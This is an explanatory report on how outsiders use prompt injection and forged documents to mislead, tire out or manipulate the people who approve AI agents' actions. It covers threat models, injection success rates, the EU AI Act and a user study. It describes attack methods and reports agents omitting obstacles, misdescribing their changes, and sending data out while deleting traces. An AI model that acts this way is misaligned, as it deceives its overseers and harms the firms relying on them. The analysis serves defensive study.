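# Attacks on Human Oversight by Third Parties Acting Through an AI System

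## AI agents, approval prompts and the people who answer them

An AI agent is a software system that pursues a goal by taking actions, such as opening web pages, editing files, sending messages or making payments, with little step-by-step direction from the person it works for. Most current agents run on a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text that can follow instructions in ordinary language. The model picks an action, the surrounding software carries it out and returns the result, and the cycle repeats until the agent finishes the job or gets stuck. OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025), a guide from a non-profit that publishes advice on software security, says these systems typically have an ability to plan, some memory of earlier steps, and access to tools. Access to tools makes supervision pressing because an agent that misreads an invoice can pay it, whereas a chatbot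 can only give someone wrong information about it.

Many agents therefore stop before a risky step and ask a person for approval. OWASP calls this pattern human-in-the-loop collaboration and gives the example of a diagnostic tool that makes recommendations but leaves the final decision to the doctor. The approver is the person whose consent the agent needs. The approval prompt is the request that the approver accepts or refuses before the action runs. The approver may also have logs, summaries of the agent's work, a written procedure and some power to stop the agent or undo what it did. The oversight layer consists of the approver, the approval prompt and any of these other aids.

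Agents ask for approval partly because models make mistakes, certain actions are hard to reverse, and a company may want a named employee to answer for every payment. The risk of attack by outsiders is also a large part of the reason. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) sets out the principle that dangerous actions and transfers of sensitive data should not happen silently. ChatGPT, the company's assistant, has a mechanism that checks whether information from a conversation is about to be sent to a third party. If so, it either blocks the transfer or shows the user the information and asks them to confirm. Without a step like that, a user may never learn that anything happened. EchoLeak, a flaw catalogued in 2025 in the office assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot, allowed text from an outsider to extract data without any action by the user, as Cross recounts in *GPT-6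 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (2026).

Approvers usually see little of what lies behind a request. A typical prompt names the action, gives a sentence or two of reasons and offers a choice between yes and no. The request may rest on forty e-mails and a dozen intermediate steps, which the approver will not open unless something looks wrong. Very often the agent itself wrote the reasons, which is a weakness even when nobody is attacking. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a review of OpenAI's safety documentation for two models from November 2026, Mowshowitz (2026) highlights the company's finding that both were more likely than the earlier GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting on their work.

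Some products have begun to drop approval prompts. Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, has a mode that runs an automatic safety check instead of asking the user to approve a command. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) reports that this mode has been the default since mid-August 2026. Human approval will probably last longer for actions that involve money or legal responsibility, which are also the actions an outsider would most like to get approved.

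### How an outsider reaches the agent

An agent has to read things its user did not write. A language model takes in the user's instructions and the text of a stranger's e-mail as one stream of words, and it has no fully reliable way of keeping the two apart. Indirect prompt injection exploits this. An outsider plants instructions in a document, web page, message or tool result, and the AI system follows them as if its user had given them. (In direct injection, the instructions come in through the conversation with the model itself.)

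Early attacks were crude. In OpenAI's example, someone edits a Wikipedia article to include instructions for any AI system that visits it, and models of the time often obeyed. Newer models mostly don't, and attackers have turned to social engineering, in which they supply a context that makes the bad request look like a normal part of the job. Outside researchers reported one such attack on ChatGPT to OpenAI in 2025, and it worked half the time in testing. OpenAI says filters that classify incoming text as malicious or ordinary usually miss these attacks, because detecting them is the same problem as detecting a lie, and the filter often lacks the context to do that.

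An attacker needs an agent that will read their content and can also do damage. OpenAI borrows a distinction from security engineering between a source, which is a way to influence the system, and a sink, which is a capability that does damage in the wrong context. For example, a mailbox that anyone can write to is a source, and permission to edit payment details is a sink. Similarly, Anthropic notes that agents operating a web browser can visit URLs, fill in forms, click buttons and download files, which gives anyone who gains influence over one many capabilities to exploit.

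In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that an outsider with less authority tricks into using its authority for them. In OWASP's example, an attacker who could not run a certain database query gets an agent with database access to run it, because the agent cannot distinguish a legitimate request from an injected one.

An approval prompt should break this arrangement, because the agent can then only propose actions. It also makes the approver the target, since only the approver now has enough authority to complete the action. An attacker who has fooled the agent still needs that person's approval, and the fooled agent is what requests it.

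### The threat, and two ways an agent can carry it

A threat model specifies who attacks, with what access, and towards what goal. OWASP describes the wider exercise of threat modelling as a structured way of looking at a system from an adversary's perspective, using four questions: what the team is working on, what can go wrong, what to do about it, and whether the team did enough.

A third-party attacker is someone other than the AI system's developer, operator or user. They have no password and cannot touch the approval screen. They can only send an e-mail or publish a page. The attacker places content where an AI agent will read it, so that the agent misleads, tires out or persuades the approver into accepting an action that the approver would refuse if they knew the facts. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security has a fuller threat model.

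An attacker can hijack an agent or misinform it. A hijacked agent follows the attacker's planted instructions, while a misinformed agent still serves its user but passes on the attacker's false information. A rough way to tell them apart is to suppose that every factual claim in the attacker's message were true. The agent was misinformed if the user would then be content with what it did, and hijacked if the user would still object.

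Suppose a firm gives an AI agent full access to its accounts mailbox. The agent reads supplier mail, matches invoices to orders and updates supplier records, but it needs the finance manager's approval to change a supplier's bank details. One morning the manager sees a prompt from the agent proposing new bank details for a supplier the firm has paid for years. The stated reason is that the supplier has written to say it has changed banks, and an invoice is due on Friday. The new account belongs to a thief, but suppliers do change banks, and most prompts like this one are legitimate.

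If the agent has been hijacked, it has followed instructions that the thief planted in the supplier's message, and any part of the approval prompt may now be the thief's work. The prompt still reaches the manager in the assistant's usual format, but it may describe the new details as checked when nobody checked them, or leave out that the message came from an address the firm had never dealt with.

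A misinformed agent receives a forged notice in which the supplier appears to announce a new account. The notice contains no instructions to the agent. The agent recognises a change of details, drafts the update and truthfully tells the manager that a notice has come in, as the firm set it up to do. The manager could see the same prompt, word for word, in both cases.

To stop injection from hijacking an agent, a developer can train the model to ignore instructions in the material it reads, or filter them out before the model reads it. The forged notice contains no instructions to ignore or remove, so even a model with perfect resistance to injection would still send the finance manager that prompt. Someone has to compare the notice with a fact from outside the mailbox to know that it is false.

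The agent could still help detect forgeries, since it could compare the notice with ten years of earlier correspondence without tiring. OpenAI expects a maximally intelligent model to resist social engineering better than a person would, but grants that this is not always feasible or worthwhile. However, resisting injection and doubting a plausible claim seem to be separate skills, and a model can improve at one while lagging in the other. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review of an Anthropic system card from September 2026, reports that the model's resistance to indirect injection improved. It also reports that the model's relative weaknesses in an audit of its general behaviour were accepting claims of authorization that it could not verify and cooperating in misuse. The audit did not test for supplier fraud, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

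The two conditions are also hard to separate in practice. A message can claim that a director has already approved something and then tell the agent what to do about it. The social engineering that OpenAI describes mostly combines the two in this way, and the company assumes that some of it will succeed and tries to limit the damage. It compares the agent to a customer service worker who can give refunds. The employer knows that some customers will lie to the worker, so the software caps the refund amount.

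For the accounts agent, the finance manager's consent serves as that cap. Unlike injection defences, it helps in principle against both kinds of agent. But the manager gets the hard cases, because the attacks that reach a person have already got past the model. OpenAI says that most of the attacks it knows of against ChatGPT fail because the model refuses, and that the mechanism that may ask the user to confirm is there for the rare cases in which the attacker has convinced the model.

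### Why this is not ordinary phishing

Thieves were sending false bank details to accounts departments long before AI agents existed to read them. In ordinary phishing, a finance manager has to judge an unsolicited message. Any fraud training they have had covers this situation, teaching them to check the sender's address, be wary of urgency, and ask why the supplier is writing now.

When an agent handles the notice, the manager judges the work of an assistant they instructed, on a task they gave it, in a layout they see every day. The manager sees only a summary, which leaves out any odd address or clumsy phrasing in the notice. They also wonder whether the agent has handled the notice correctly instead of who really wrote it, and if the agent was misinformed, the answer is more or less yes.

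Agent-mediated deception means deceiving a person through an AI agent that the person trusts and has given a task. An experiment with 303 participants has tested how often people see through it. In one respect it is harder for the attacker than direct phishing, because the attacker must get past the agent as well as fool the person, and the agent may spot the fraud or decline to act.

### How often injection still succeeds

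Models have become much harder for attackers to manipulate. Most of the evidence comes from system cards, in which developers publish their tests of new models.

When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, against prompt injection through a browser, no attack succeeded in any of 129 scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. On a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time, down from 5.5% with the earlier Opus 4.8. Claude Opus 5.5 came out two months after Opus 5, and Anthropic reports in its *System Card* (2026) that the new model's results were similar to those of Opus 5 or better on every injection test the company ran.

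Cheaper models can be less resistant to hidden commands, and a firm that wants an agent to read supplier mail all day has an obvious reason to pick one. In coding and computer-use tests, Claude Haiku 5.5, Anthropic's budget model from October 2026, largely matched the company's best models against adaptive attackers, who adjust their attempts as they go. Pogorelec's *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) reports that it was less resistant than Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 on the Gray Swan benchmark. Most of its remaining weakness showed up when it operated a computer through the graphical screen. Most of these tests left out the extra safeguards that Anthropic runs in its products, so the products may be more resistant than the results suggest.

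According to Cross, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), the October update to its safety documentation, reports that GPT-6 Sol scored 99.99% for robustness against direct injection and 97.13% against indirect injection. As failure rates, these are about one attack in 10,000 and one in 35. An agent that reads a public mailbox is exposed to indirect injection. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) described the same pattern in August for an earlier model, with few failures in direct conversation and more when the attack came through tools and outside content.

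These numbers can't fairly be used to rank the two companies, because the tests differ in their attacks, settings and how many tries the attacker gets. The models tested also date from the summer and early autumn of 2026. Since then, OpenAI has released GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic has released Claude Mythos 5.2, which Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, calls the most powerful model in the world.

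A low success rate on a fixed set of attacks is weak evidence of how a product will hold up against an attacker who studies it and tailors the attempt to it. An outside firm working for Anthropic ran 72 injection scenarios ten times each against Claude Code's automatic mode and recorded a success rate of 0.00%. According to Heaton, the security researcher Johann Rehberger later succeeded in roughly 60 to 80% of a small number of targeted attempts. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark built on long office tasks, reports successful attacks on the leading models of every provider, including Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor is a security vendor with an interest in that result, but the result is consistent with OpenAI's admission in December 2025, cited by The Decoder, that injection may never be fully solved.

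Even a low failure rate can be useful to an attacker, because e-mail costs almost nothing to send. If a thief wrote to a thousand accounts departments and each ran an agent that failed one time in 35, about 29 finance managers would receive a request from a hijacked agent. The real number could be much higher or lower, because OpenAI's test attacks are not a sample of what arrives in company mailboxes. The count also excludes forged notices that contain no instructions.

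## Who the attacker is and where the oversight process can be attacked

The thief in the bank-details example can influence the firm only through what they get the agent to read. A better-placed attacker may have broken into a real supplier's mailbox and can send the forged notice from the right address, within a genuine correspondence. This attacker is still a third party because they have no account at the firm, but the agent has far fewer signs that the notice is forged.

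Attackers also differ in what they know. Someone who sends the same notice to a thousand firms knows nothing about any of them, but an attacker who has picked one firm may know which suppliers it pays and roughly when invoices fall due. They could perhaps also buy the same assistant to see what its approval prompts look like. It is safer to plan for this better-informed attacker. Even they rarely see what the manager decides, and may have to wait to see whether the money arrives.

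An attacker can try many times to hijack the agent, because a failed attempt may have no consequences for them. If one attempt in 35 succeeds against GPT-6 Sol, an attacker who makes 35 independent attempts has a 64% chance of hijacking the agent at least once. This is only a rough guide, since real attempts are not independent. If the agent discards failed attempts without reporting them, the manager never learns that anyone was trying. An attacker who targets the manager directly gets fewer tries, because a manager who recognises one request as fraud will be on guard for others.

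Usually the attacker wants the approver to accept a harmful request. The miss rate, the share of bad requests that the approver accepts, measures how well the approver resists this. But an attacker who wants to hurt a supplier might prefer that the approver refuse that supplier's genuine request. The false refusal rate, the share of legitimate requests that the approver refuses, measures this kind of error. An attacker may also just want to keep the approver busy while something else goes through. A defence has to deal with all three goals at once, because if the approver refused everything, the miss rate would be zero but the firm couldn't pay its suppliers.

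### A map of the oversight process

The threat model from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security covers a much wider range of attackers, including foreign governments, criminals who want a ransom, bribed employees and misaligned models, which pursue aims their developers and users did not intend. In *Secure Human Oversight of AI*, Ditz, Lazar and colleagues (2025) treat human oversight as if it were a software application, so they can use standard methods for finding software weaknesses. They begin with a data-flow diagram, which shows the people and systems involved, with arrows for the data that passes between them.

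The AI system sends data about its operation to the people who oversee it, and they send back interventions, such as a correction or a shutdown command. The overseers pass the data to a separate oversight IT system, which analyses it and returns advice. Users give the AI system inputs and receive its outputs, and they can also report problems directly to the overseers. Management gives the overseers instructions and receives their reports, and an external advisory board supplies guidelines.

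A privilege boundary is a point where data passes between parties with different rights. Ditz and colleagues count the right to intervene as a privilege, which places the AI system below its overseers. They find five boundaries: between users and the AI system, users and overseers, overseers and the AI system, overseers and management, and overseers and the advisory board.

The accounts department fits this diagram imperfectly because the finance manager is both a user, who gave the agent its task, and the overseer. Ditz and colleagues call this role duality. In their worked example of an eye clinic, a doctor uses an AI system to read retinal scans and also oversees it. The doctor might neglect the oversight if doing it properly would expose their own mistake. The finance manager has a milder conflict of interest because they want Friday's invoice paid.

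The accounts department mostly lacks a separate oversight IT system, and the manager gets advice from the AI system they are supposed to oversee. Suppliers can count as users, because the category covers anyone who interacts with the AI system, so the direct arrow from users to overseers does exist. The real supplier can telephone the manager without going through the agent, but unless the manager calls first, this will probably happen only after the money has gone missing.

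The model's general list of entry points consists of the users' login, the overseers' login and management's access. The thief uses none of them. The eye clinic example is closer to the thief's case because the patient is also an entry point there, and an attack through the patient, like the forged notice, needs no password. Ditz and colleagues imagine an attacker who poses as a patient and wears contact lenses that look normal to the staff but change how the AI system reads the scan.

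### What the threat model protects

An asset is anything that the defender wants to protect. The model lists two physical assets, the overseers' login credentials and sensitive data about users, and seven abstract ones. Three of the abstract assets are the traditional concerns of computer security:

- **Confidentiality:** people without authorisation cannot read sensitive information.
- **Integrity:** data and functions are correct.
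- **Availability:** the oversight application works whenever someone needs it.

The other four are conditions for effective oversight that Sarah Sterz and colleagues set out in 2024:

- **Epistemic access:** overseers know enough about the AI system and understand the consequences of their interventions.
- **Causal power:** overseers can actually change what the system does.
- **Self-control:** overseers govern their own actions. Fatigue, intoxication or a threat from someone else can take this away.
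- **Fitting intentions:** overseers want to do the job for the right reasons. A bribe can destroy this, and poor working conditions can wear it down.

These four conditions are the most useful part of the model for an approver, because a firm could have secure servers and a working approval screen and still have nobody able to make a sensible decision.

### The six STRIDE threats at the accounts department

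Ditz and colleagues look for threats to these assets using STRIDE, a checklist that Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg published at Microsoft in 1999. Its name is an acronym for the six kinds of threat it lists.

*Spoofing* means acting under a false identity. Under this heading, the model mainly covers the theft of an overseer's login, for example through phishing or by intercepting a remote connection. Most of its discussion of social engineering also appears here. The thief does use a false identity, but poses as the supplier rather than an overseer and doesn't need anyone's password.

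*Tampering* means maliciously changing a system or its data. Ditz and colleagues classify prompt injection as tampering and describe an attacker who sends the injected prompt through a user's account or inserts it into intercepted traffic. The attack damages integrity, because the AI system no longer works as intended, and epistemic access, because the overseers no longer know how the system behaves. This description fits the hijacked agent well if the mailbox is added as a route.

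The misinformed agent is harder to classify. The notice was false when the thief wrote it, and nobody changed the model or altered a message in transit. Integrity includes the correctness of data, so a broad reading of the term would cover the notice. But protecting integrity would then mean finding out whether a supplier really changed banks, which is a different job from securing a computer system.

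*Repudiation* covers prohibited operations that are hard to trace because the records are poor. The model's examples include injection, bribery and coercion, followed by someone altering the logs. At the accounts department, even accurate logs could be unhelpful, because they would show a normal request and the manager's approval.

*Information disclosure* means reading data without permission. Ditz and colleagues expect attackers to be most interested in the data that passes between the AI system, the overseers and the oversight IT system. An attacker who had read a month of approval prompts would know what a normal one looks like.

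A *denial-of-service* attack stops legitimate users from using a system. In the model, attackers shut down the oversight IT system by flooding a network with traffic or exploiting a software flaw. The overseers then lose the system's advice, and with it some epistemic access. If the attack also cuts off their own connection, they lose causal power too.

*Elevation of privilege* means gaining rights one should not have. The model describes an AI system that gains rights similar to its overseers' and can then override them. The accounts agent does not need such rights, because the manager's approval gives it the authority it lacked for the exact action the thief wanted.

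Ditz and colleagues recommend, as a minimum, intrusion detection, encryption, management of network traffic, transparency about a system's components and training data, training for overseers, and red teaming, in which a team imitates attackers to find weaknesses. The first four would not help against the forged notice. Intrusion detection would find nothing because nobody has broken in, and encryption protects the thief's e-mail as well as anyone else's. Traffic management guards against floods of messages, but the thief sends only one, and a list of software components contains no information about a supplier's bank.

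The training that Ditz and colleagues recommend is more promising. It includes simulated phishing and practice at recognising people who impersonate authority figures, so it covers a broader range of social engineering than their threat analysis does. However, like ordinary fraud training, it may not prepare a manager for a prompt from the firm's own agent. Red teaming would also help, provided the team tests the manager's decisions as well as the software.

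### Adding the approver's attention and beliefs

The threat model already includes most of the material needed to cover the approver's mind. Its summary of Sterz's conditions lists fatigue as a threat to self-control, but its analysis of denial of service never mentions self-control. It also cites research on attacks that manipulate an AI system's explanations, but omits these attacks from the STRIDE analysis. Listing the approver's attention and beliefs as separate assets would close these gaps.

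Attention is limited, so an attacker can use it up. Suppose that the manager checks a change of bank details by phoning the supplier, has time for ten calls a day, and normally gets six requests, and can therefore check them all. If an attacker causes thirty additional plausible requests to arrive in a day, the manager can check only ten of the 36. A forged request then has a 28% chance of being caught if the manager chooses at random. Thirty extra e-mails would not trigger any network monitor, and because the computers are still working normally, availability is unaffected under the model's definition.

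The firm also has to decide what to do with the 26 requests that nobody checks. If it holds them, the attacker has delayed payments to genuine suppliers, but if it lets them through, the thief probably gets paid. A firm that had only thought about server capacity might not have decided this in advance, leaving the manager to improvise at the end of a long day.

The protection a belief needs depends on its subject. The manager can verify what the proposed action will do by reading the actual command, and what the agent checked before proposing it by reading a reliable log. But only the supplier or its bank can confirm whether the supplier really changed banks.

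The model's list of assets reduces epistemic access to understanding how the AI system works. The manager could meet that standard and still pay the thief. The fuller definition also requires overseers to understand the consequences of what they do. The manager fails this requirement because they do not know that saying yes will send money to the thief.

A threat model that protects an approver's beliefs can reasonably be limited to those the approver needs in order to decide on a particular request. Without this limit, it could become unmanageably broad, since nearly every fraud depends on a false belief. A change of bank details may involve four or five such beliefs, few enough for a firm to list with a way to check each.

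### Other ways of classifying the attacks

Attackers have always exploited the gap between what a system does and what the people responsible for it understand. Dykstra (2026) argues in *Accountable partial understanding* that AI agents widen this gap because they now write, explain and help to authorise the work that people are supposed to check. Outsiders can also manipulate an agent more easily than a human colleague. An agent tends to sound equally fluent whether or not it has good grounds for what it says, while a human colleague is more likely to admit to being unsure.

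Dykstra divides attacks into four categories, which overlap by design:

- **Intent:** the attacker exploits the room for interpretation in the agent's instructions. "Keep supplier records up to date" does not specify what counts as proof that a record is out of date.
- **Evidence:** the attacker supplies or distorts the evidence behind a decision. A letter announcing new bank details is evidence that someone sent a letter, and the manager may take it as evidence that the supplier changed banks.
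- **Delegation:** the attacker exploits the authority that people have given the agent. Dykstra includes cases where a person rubber-stamps an action because the agent has presented it as urgent.
- **Human comprehension:** the attacker shapes what people see, when they see it and how it is framed, or takes advantage of approval fatigue, the loss of careful reading that follows many prompts.

The misinformed agent, which had no place in STRIDE, fits under the category of evidence. Dykstra considers evidence most vulnerable when the workflow that produces it also benefits from the conclusion. An obvious case is an agent that proposes a change and reports having checked it.

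Because the categories overlap, a firm could not use them to count incidents or to decide which department should fix a weakness. The forged notice, for example, fits at least three of them. Dykstra says the analysis is the same whether the attacker is a person, an automated system or a person directing agents. That keeps the argument general but leaves open how much access an attack requires. Dykstra supports the taxonomy with reasoning and worked examples, and proposes two measures for testing the safeguards that follow from it.

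OWASP's guide to agent threats comes closest to describing the approver's situation. It has one entry for resource overload, in which attackers exhaust an AI system's computing power or memory, and another for overwhelming the human in the loop. The second entry covers reviewers who face too many requests, artificial time pressure or overly complex decisions, as well as attackers who hide critical information from the reviewer or gradually erode the reviewer's trust in the system. A manager who no longer trusts the agent may wrongly refuse genuine changes.

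Another entry, on human manipulation, includes a scenario that closely resembles the bank-details example. An attacker uses indirect prompt injection to make a business assistant replace a supplier's bank details with the attacker's own, and the user trusts the assistant and makes the transfer. The attacker has compromised the agent here, so the scenario does not cover an agent that is misinformed.

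The *Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, a shorter list that OWASP (2025) compiled with input from more than 100 contributors, fills some of this gap with an entry called human-agent trust exploitation. Sotiropoulos (2026), one of the list's leaders, explains in a set of slides titled *Agentic Security* that attackers can supply misleading context, which the agent then repeats to its user. In the slides' example, a false entry in an assistant's memory influences how it verifies a supplier payment against policy requirements. The assistant tells a finance worker that the payment is safe because it has verified those requirements, and the worker approves a fraudulent payment. In such an attack, the agent may not be following any planted instructions.

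The table places several attacks on the accounts department under the three schemes. Some of the placements are debatable, especially for Dykstra's overlapping categories.

| Attack | Ditz and colleagues | Dykstra | OWASP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted instructions make the agent request a change of bank details | Tampering | Intent | Human manipulation |
| A forged notice leads a loyal agent to request the change | No clear place | Evidence | Human-agent trust exploitation |
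| Extra requests leave the manager no time to check | No clear place | Human comprehension | Overwhelming the human in the loop |
| The manager loses trust in the agent and refuses a genuine change | No clear place | No clear place | Overwhelming the human in the loop |
| The thief steals the manager's login | Spoofing | No clear place | Identity spoofing |

All three schemes treat the person who supervises an AI system as a target, but none estimates how often attacks on that person succeed. Ditz and colleagues recommend that firms rate each threat by how easy it is to exploit and how much damage it could do, but they give no ratings of their own. The advantage of their scheme is its diagram, which makes a firm trace every path to the approver. OWASP has the better list of what can go wrong when an attacker reaches the approver, but it does not say what an approver needs to decide well.

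OWASP's remedies can also conflict with one another. To reduce overload, it suggests automating low-risk approvals, limiting the number of notifications and giving reviewers short AI-written explanations. A manager who relies on those explanations has less to read, but anyone who can influence them has more control over what the manager believes. Ditz and colleagues warn that AI tools built to help overseers may themselves become targets. An attacker can also exploit a limit on notifications by filling the quota, which can keep genuine requests from reaching the manager.

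### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

Some organisations will have a legal duty to provide human oversight. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use (*Article 14*, artificialintelligenceact.eu). The oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights.

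The adopted law is more specific than the original proposal. According to *EU AI Act human oversight*, a guide to the legislation, Article 14(4) lists five things overseers must be able to do: understand the system's capacities and limitations and monitor it for problems, remain aware of automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little checking), interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse the output, and stop the system. Under Article 26(2), the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must support them.

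These requirements correspond fairly well to two of Sterz's conditions. Understanding and interpreting the system are parts of epistemic access, and the ability to reverse its output or stop it is causal power. The requirements also refer to automation bias, in which a person can have all the information and authority they need and still defer to the machine. But being aware of this bias is weak protection against someone deliberately exploiting it.

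Article 14 does not specifically address outsiders who deceive the overseer. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. That should cover a hijacked agent, but it is less clear that it covers a forged notice, which exploits no flaw in the software. A finance manager could have all five abilities in Article 14(4), correctly understand that the agent is reporting a notice it received, and still approve the payment. Oversight that fails whenever someone lies to the agent is arguably not "effective" in the sense of Article 14, but the text does not settle this.

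These duties do not apply yet. The obligations for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published that July, postponed them. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives the new date as 2 December 2027 for systems in the areas listed in Annex III, which include hiring, education and credit scoring. Article 14 applies from 2 August 2028 to high-risk systems under Annex I, which concerns products that EU safety law already regulates. An agent that only updates supplier records would probably not count as high-risk under either annex, so the firm would have to decide for itself how much protection its finance manager needs.

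## Misleading the approver about what an action does

An attacker misleads an approver by giving them a false belief about what an action will do. The finance manager, for example, thinks the money is going to a supplier when it is not. An agent can cause the same kind of false belief by mistake, so experiments without an attacker are also useful evidence of how well people notice such errors.

### False descriptions, selective truth and circular evidence

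A false description states something untrue about the action, for example that the agent checked the supplier's new account when it did not. Coding agents write false descriptions even when nobody is attacking them. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Gong, Pinna and colleagues, 2026) examines 23,247 pull requests, which are proposed changes to a software project that a maintainer accepts or rejects. In 1.7% of them the agent's description badly mismatched the code, with rates from 0.4% for Devin to 8.7% for GitHub Copilot. These figures are approximate because the automatic score behind them missed almost half of the mismatches in a hand-labelled sample and raised some false alarms. Among 432 flawed descriptions that the researchers sorted by hand, the most common fault, at 45.4%, was claiming changes that the agent had not made.

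Maintainers accepted 28.3% of the badly mismatched requests, compared with 80.0% of the rest. This gap may overstate how well they detect misleading descriptions, because some of the mismatched requests were probably unfinished work that nobody would have accepted anyway. Maintainers can also open the code and compare it with the description, while the finance manager has much less to compare a prompt with.

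With selective truth, every statement in the prompt is accurate, but a fact that would change the approver's mind is missing. In 22.0% of the flawed descriptions, the agent had left out significant changes. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from accounting. A user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor only the summary totals. Planted instructions in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a report, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The user approved the auditor as a recipient, the agent is allowed to send files, and the file name is unremarkable, but the request doesn't mention that the agent put the raw rows in the file several steps earlier.

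Evidence is circular when it comes from the party that benefits from approval. Suppose the finance manager asks the agent whether the new account is genuine, and the agent replies that the account number matches the supplier's letter. The reply is true, but the thief wrote the letter. Phoning the number printed on it would be no better. The manager needs a source the thief could not have altered, such as a phone number the firm has had on file for years.

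### Automation bias

Even when a check is available, automation bias often leads people to skip it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra effort, or when they viewed AI more favourably. The bias seems to vary in strength with the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result.

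Research on automation distinguishes errors of commission, in which people follow bad advice, from errors of omission, in which they miss a problem that the machine did not flag. False descriptions mostly encourage errors of commission, and selectively true ones encourage errors of omission. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a paper on AI systems that audit software, summarises this research and warns that explanations can make people rely on a machine too much, and that they reduce this over-reliance only when checking the machine's answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. An agent's stated reasons may therefore make the finance manager less careful, because they don't make it any quicker to check whether a supplier changed banks.

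### The HAT-Lab experiment

In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested how often people detect agent-mediated deception. They built HAT-Lab (Human-Agent Trust Laboratory), a simulated workplace where people do ordinary jobs with an agent's help, using realistic materials such as CVs and a working e-mail client. The researchers arranged for something to go wrong in each of the nine jobs.

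| Participant's task | What the agent got wrong |
|---|---|
| Write cover letters | Put an odd spelling in a letter |
| Choose the best candidate from several CVs | Overrated one candidate |
| Write a medical report from a questionnaire | Reported a dangerously high risk score for a patient who was not severely ill |
| Assess a job applicant's code | Gave a flawed assessment |
| Answer a question with cited sources | Made up the citations |
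| Find a software library for a new function | Recommended a malicious package |
| Book a health appointment and a flight | Put private health information in the flight booking |
| Review and answer e-mail | Sent personal data to an outsider and deleted the traces |
| Choose a ride | Overstated one company's price |

Most of these agents were hijacked. The one that recommended the malicious package was closer to a misinformed agent, because it trusted a false guide in its own knowledge base. The flight booking involved no obvious attacker, since the agent carried information over from one task to the next. All the agents ran on GPT-4o, now an old model. Newer models would resist many of the attacks, but the experiment is about what people do once an attack has got past the model.

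The 303 participants came from Prolific, a website that recruits people for research. Of these, 89% had a degree, 39% worked in IT or other technical roles, and 87% used language models frequently or every day. About three quarters felt confident that they could spot problems in an AI system's output. Each person did three of the nine jobs in a session of roughly 40 minutes.

Participants saw one of three warnings. The weakest was a static notice at the start of the session. The second was a small reminder beside every answer from the agent. The third was an alert that interrupted the work when the agent produced suspicious output, and participants had to acknowledge it before continuing. A questionnaire later asked whether they had noticed anything unusual or questionable. Li and colleagues counted both "yes" and "unsure" as noticing, but credited people with identifying the attack only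 if they described it correctly.

Of the people who got the static notice, 8.6% noticed something odd and 2.7% identified the attack. With the reminders, 20.0% noticed something odd. With interrupting alerts, 25.0% noticed something odd and 17.2% identified the attack. Only 24% of the people who got the static notice remembered seeing it, so their results are probably close to those of people with no warning.

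The alerts helped much more with some jobs than with others. The share of people who noticed rose from 6.3% to 40% for the cover letters and from 9.8% to 50% for the made-up citations, but only from 7.9% to 15% for the ride prices and from 9.3% to 15% for the e-mail. Li and colleagues attribute this to the effort of checking, since looking over a letter is quicker than comparing travel options or deciding whether an e-mail is authentic. Each figure for alerts is based on only about 20 people, so the pattern is plausible at best. If it holds, an alert on a change of bank details would help little unless the manager also had a quick way to check the account.

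### Experts, habits of mind and reassuring warnings

Technical professionals did slightly worse than other participants. With the static notice, they spotted 6.8% of the problems, compared with 9.6% for the others, and they also spotted fewer with reminders and alerts. None of them spotted the malicious package, while 8.1% of the others did. Li and colleagues call this the expert's paradox and suggest that experts use their knowledge to judge an agent's output but assume that the agent itself is working properly.

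Li and colleagues also use participants' comments to identify six patterns of thought behind the failures:

- **Task-focused tunnelling:** people concentrate so hard on finishing the job that they have no attention left for security.
- **Partial verification:** they check the first few results and trust the rest.
- **Utility override:** the agent is so useful that they put up with risks they know about.
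- **Transparency preference:** they take a warning as a sign that the system is well made.
- **Algorithmic adherence:** they assume that an agent that performs well must also be safe, and leave the judgement to it.
- **Vigilance degradation:** good experiences make them less careful over time, which overlaps with approval fatigue.

On this account, the patterns reinforce one another. Someone finds the agent useful, checks less because nothing goes wrong, and eventually stops checking. The comments make this believable, but Li and colleagues don't report how many people showed each pattern, and a 40-minute session is too short to show much about a gradual decline.

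A warning that fails to prevent an attack may still increase the user's trust in the agent. Participants who missed an attack often reported trusting AI more afterwards, especially if they had seen reminders or alerts. An IT professional who missed an attack said that the alert "improved my overall sense of safety". In the group with alerts, people who missed the attack rated the experience 4.59 out of 5 for pleasantness, compared with 3.96 among those who noticed it.

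In the groups with reminders and alerts, more than 90% of those who noticed an attack said they would be more cautious in future. Li and colleagues conclude that people learn from experiencing an attack in a safe setting, and they propose HAT-Lab as a training simulator as well as a research tool. But those who noticed were a minority who may have been naturally wary, and they were only stating an intention.

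### Problems with the HAT-Lab results

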